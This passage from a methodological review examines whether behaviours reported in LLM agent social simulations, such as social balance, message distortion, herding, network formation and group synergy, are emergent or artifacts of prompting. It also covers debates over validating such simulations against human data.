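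Cisneros-Velarde (2024) studied social balance, the idea that people avoid situations such as being friends with two people who are enemies. In a balanced group of three, all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. In that study, agents read who liked whom and then chose a positive or negative opinion. The auditors gave the agents personalities, had them talk in a group instead of reading a list of relationships, and let them describe their opinions freely. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent.

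The auditors conclude that the emergent balance vanishes, but balance still became much more common during the redesigned runs. These runs started from all 64 possible combinations of opinions, of which only 5, or about 8 percent, are balanced by the auditors' definition. General friendliness could explain the increase without any preference for balance. If each of the six opinions in a group were independently positive 84 percent of the time, all three agents would be friends in about 35 percent of groups. The auditors did find that agents in the redesigned runs were markedly friendlier and kept both friends when those friends disliked each other.

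It is also unclear how much of the drop came from hiding the experiment's purpose. Replacing the list of relationships with conversation removed a clue to the theory, but it also removed information about them, and an agent that doesn't know two of its friends are enemies has no imbalance to resolve.

Liu, Zhang and others (2025) adapted the telephone game for a chain of 15 agents, each of which retells a message to the next. The original prompt included the instruction to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message lost its meaning faster. The auditors found no significant difference between chains without the instruction and chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the p-value of 0.079 is weak evidence that the two are the same.

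Here the stricter design made the unrequested distortion more visible, because the instruction had been suppressing it. That doesn't show that the distortion is emergent in the strict sense. A single agent that rewrote its own message 15 times might garble it just as badly, and the source would then be the model rather than the group.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) tested whether an agent changes its answer to a multiple-choice question after reading what other agents chose. The auditors replaced the list of answers with a conversation, in which prompts told the other agents which answer to favor. The odds that the tested agent changed its answer were 1.54 times as high in the original version as in the redesign. For example, if 50 percent of answers changed in the original, 39 percent would change in the redesign. The auditors report that the herd effect weakened overall and disappeared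 in some configurations. It may have weakened because the agent was less sure there was a majority when it had to infer one from conversation.

The result of De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) held up best. Their agents joined a social network one at a time and chose friends. A few agents ended up with very many friends and most with few, as in many human networks. In the original study, agents could see how many friends everyone had. The auditors hid these numbers and instead had each newcomer talk briefly with every existing member and choose friends based on its impressions. With 300 agents, each run required almost 45,000 conversations. The distribution of friends had much the same shape as before. This is good evidence that agents can produce such a network without seeing friend counts, although 300 agents is a small number for establishing the exact shape of the distribution.

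### From these results to a general claim

The auditors conclude that much of what researchers interpret as emergent social behavior is an artifact of their methods. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most studies use prompts that steer the agents or reveal the experiment.
2. In such a study, agents could produce the result by following instructions or recalling a textbook.
3. When the auditors removed the steering and the clues, reported behaviors shrank, disappeared or reversed.
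4. Many reported behaviors are therefore artifacts and not products of the agents' interaction.

The claim that most studies steer or reveal too much rests on language models' verdicts, but it would probably hold even if some of those verdicts were wrong. If half the studies that failed Minimal-Control had really met it, more than a quarter of all the studies would still fail. The reasoning about instructions also seems right, because when an agent shows confirmation bias that its prompt told it to show, this is good evidence only that the model follows instructions.

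These two premises show that many claims lack support, not that they are false. The stronger conclusion depends on reruns of only five experiments, which the auditors chose partly for their flaws. One of the five results survived, and a good part of the effect remained in two others. None of the five experiments is an open-ended society, so the reruns don't show whether Smallville's gossip or the removal act in *Emergence World* would survive similar changes.

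A result can also be called an artifact either because people don't behave that way or because the agents' influence on one another didn't produce it. Realism concerns only the first reason. A convention that 80 agents form is still a convention among agents, even if no human group would form it.

In a note on scope, the auditors exempt studies that ask only whether a group of machines shows some behavior, without claiming that the group resembles a human one. Yet their table includes open-ended societies, and a reader could easily take the score of zero for Realism as a failure. Comparison with humans is optional for Moltbook, whose participants are supposed to be AI agents, but it matters more for Smallville, which Park and colleagues presented as a simulation of believable human behavior.

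### The dispute over validation

The requirement to compare simulations with human data comes from an older dispute over agent-based models, which social scientists have built since the 1970s. In these models, many simple agents follow rules and the modeler observes the resulting pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe two long-standing complaints, that the agents were too simple and that modelers could adjust the rules to fit almost any data. Attempts to replicate the models nearly always failed, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs.

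Using language models addresses the complaint that earlier simulations were too simple, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that these models probably make validation harder, because nobody can inspect why a model gave a particular answer. A model may also portray groups as stereotypes, reproduce events from its training text, or give an agent false memories. Many of the studies they reviewed relied only on people's judgments of how believable the agents were.

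Believability can be a misleading test. The more a simulated Valentine's Day party resembles other such parties, the more believable it is, but also the more likely it is that the model learned it from training text. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly criticizes heavy reliance on manual checks and on models' reports about themselves. A better method is to compare a simulation's output with large surveys of human attitudes. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) gives the example of AgentSociety, whose designers do this.

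On the other side, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend these simulations in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They define the simulations as a way to generate "accurate and verifiable data" that can stand in for data from human subjects. Their position is about how researchers could develop the method, so it could hold even if most existing studies fall short. The two sides seem to disagree more about the method's prospects than about the need for accuracy. Anthis and colleagues also treat research that uses social science to understand language models as a related but separate field, and most experiments on agent societies fit better in that field.

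Larooij and Törnberg borrow a sensible standard from earlier work on simulation, that a model's output should be accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. Testing a model meant to predict how people will vote therefore requires data about people, but reruns with isolated agents or altered prompts are much more useful than human data for finding out whether agents influence one another.

### Looking for information that only the group carries

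A clean prompt isn't enough to show that agents are more than a collection of individuals. Riedl therefore looks for information that the agents carry together but not separately. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails, and an observer tries to predict an outcome that depends on whether their choices match. The observer needs to know both choices to make a reliable prediction.

| What decides the outcome | What one choice reveals | What both reveal | Kind of information |
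|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's choice | Everything if it is Ann's, nothing if it is Ben's | Everything | Unique |
| The choice they share, because they always choose alike | Everything | Nothing more | Redundant |
| Whether two independent choices match | Nothing | Everything | Synergistic |

The information that two agents carry about an outcome is the sum of these parts:

total information = unique to Ann + unique to Ben + redundant + synergistic

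Riedl takes synergistic information about the future as a sign of emergence. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl wrote with Fernando Rosas, notes that the full calculation becomes impractical with six or more agents. For groups of ten, Riedl therefore uses shortcuts. One takes each of the 45 pairs of agents and measures how much their current guesses reveal together, but not separately, about the pair's next guesses. Another looks at the whole group:

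score = information in the group's current error about its next error − sum of the information in each agent's current guess about that error

A positive score means that the group as a whole gives more information about its future than the sum of what each member gives alone. The score can miss synergy when agents carry the same information, because the formula subtracts that information once for each agent. If the group's error gives 0.4 bits about the next error and each of ten guesses gives 0.05 bits, the score is 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1, even if all ten guesses give the same 0.05 bits.

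The agents played the game in which ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The main experiment had 200 groups in each of three conditions. Every prompt included an instruction to start with the midpoint of the remaining range, which is a good strategy for one player but makes ten identical players overshoot together. In the plain condition, agents received little else. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character, and one cited its experience of "corraling cattle" to justify a guess near the middle. In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what others might guess.

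| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| What three agents' guesses reveal about the group's next error | About zero | About zero | Clearly above zero |

Synergy between pairs was least common in the condition where agents coordinated best. Riedl interprets the plain groups as having synergy without alignment on a goal. When agents thought about one another, their guesses contained information about where the group was heading, but a third agent's guesses added almost no information to the best pair's. These groups had become more aligned, and much of the information in their members' guesses was redundant. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

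Some of the synergy probably comes from the game itself. All ten agents adjust to the same feedback, so the total of their current guesses helps predict the next total in a way that no single guess can, even if no agent considers the others.

Riedl tried to remove this effect by comparing the agents with simulated players that follow the midpoint strategy mechanically. In a version that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the groups that thought about others showed synergy between pairs beyond this baseline (p = 0.025). When Riedl instead removed simple trends over time, only the other two conditions passed. The mechanical baseline is better because it accounts for what agents would do by following the feedback independently. But the result needs replication, because it reverses depending on which correction is used.

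The score for the whole group has a similar weakness. Its median was above zero in all three conditions, and a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. Yet only about 3.5 percent of individual groups were significant at the usual 5 percent level, fewer than chance alone should produce.

Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 and also showed synergy, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about how to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

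Riedl's prompts also seem to conflict with the auditors' principles. As part of the instruction to think about others, Riedl asked agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to adapt their guesses "to complement the group". That is a fairly direct request for complementary behavior, so the behavior is not emergent in the strict sense. The information test cannot detect that the behavior was requested, because it uses only the guesses. Which agents guessed high and which guessed low could still be emergent, since the prompt did not specify this.

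Riedl and Rosas go further and propose that behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would exclude some of the clearest cases. Once every agent in a naming game says M, their choices no longer vary, so they carry no information. Yet if one group settles on M and another on Q, each has formed a convention that no prompt specified. Synergy is therefore better suited to detecting complementary roles than shared conventions.

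Applying the test to a simulated town would be difficult. Researchers would have to choose which outcome to predict and how far ahead, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine either choice. Researchers would also need many repeated observations, and the Valentine's Day party in Smallville happened only once, whereas a guessing game provides a new observation every round.
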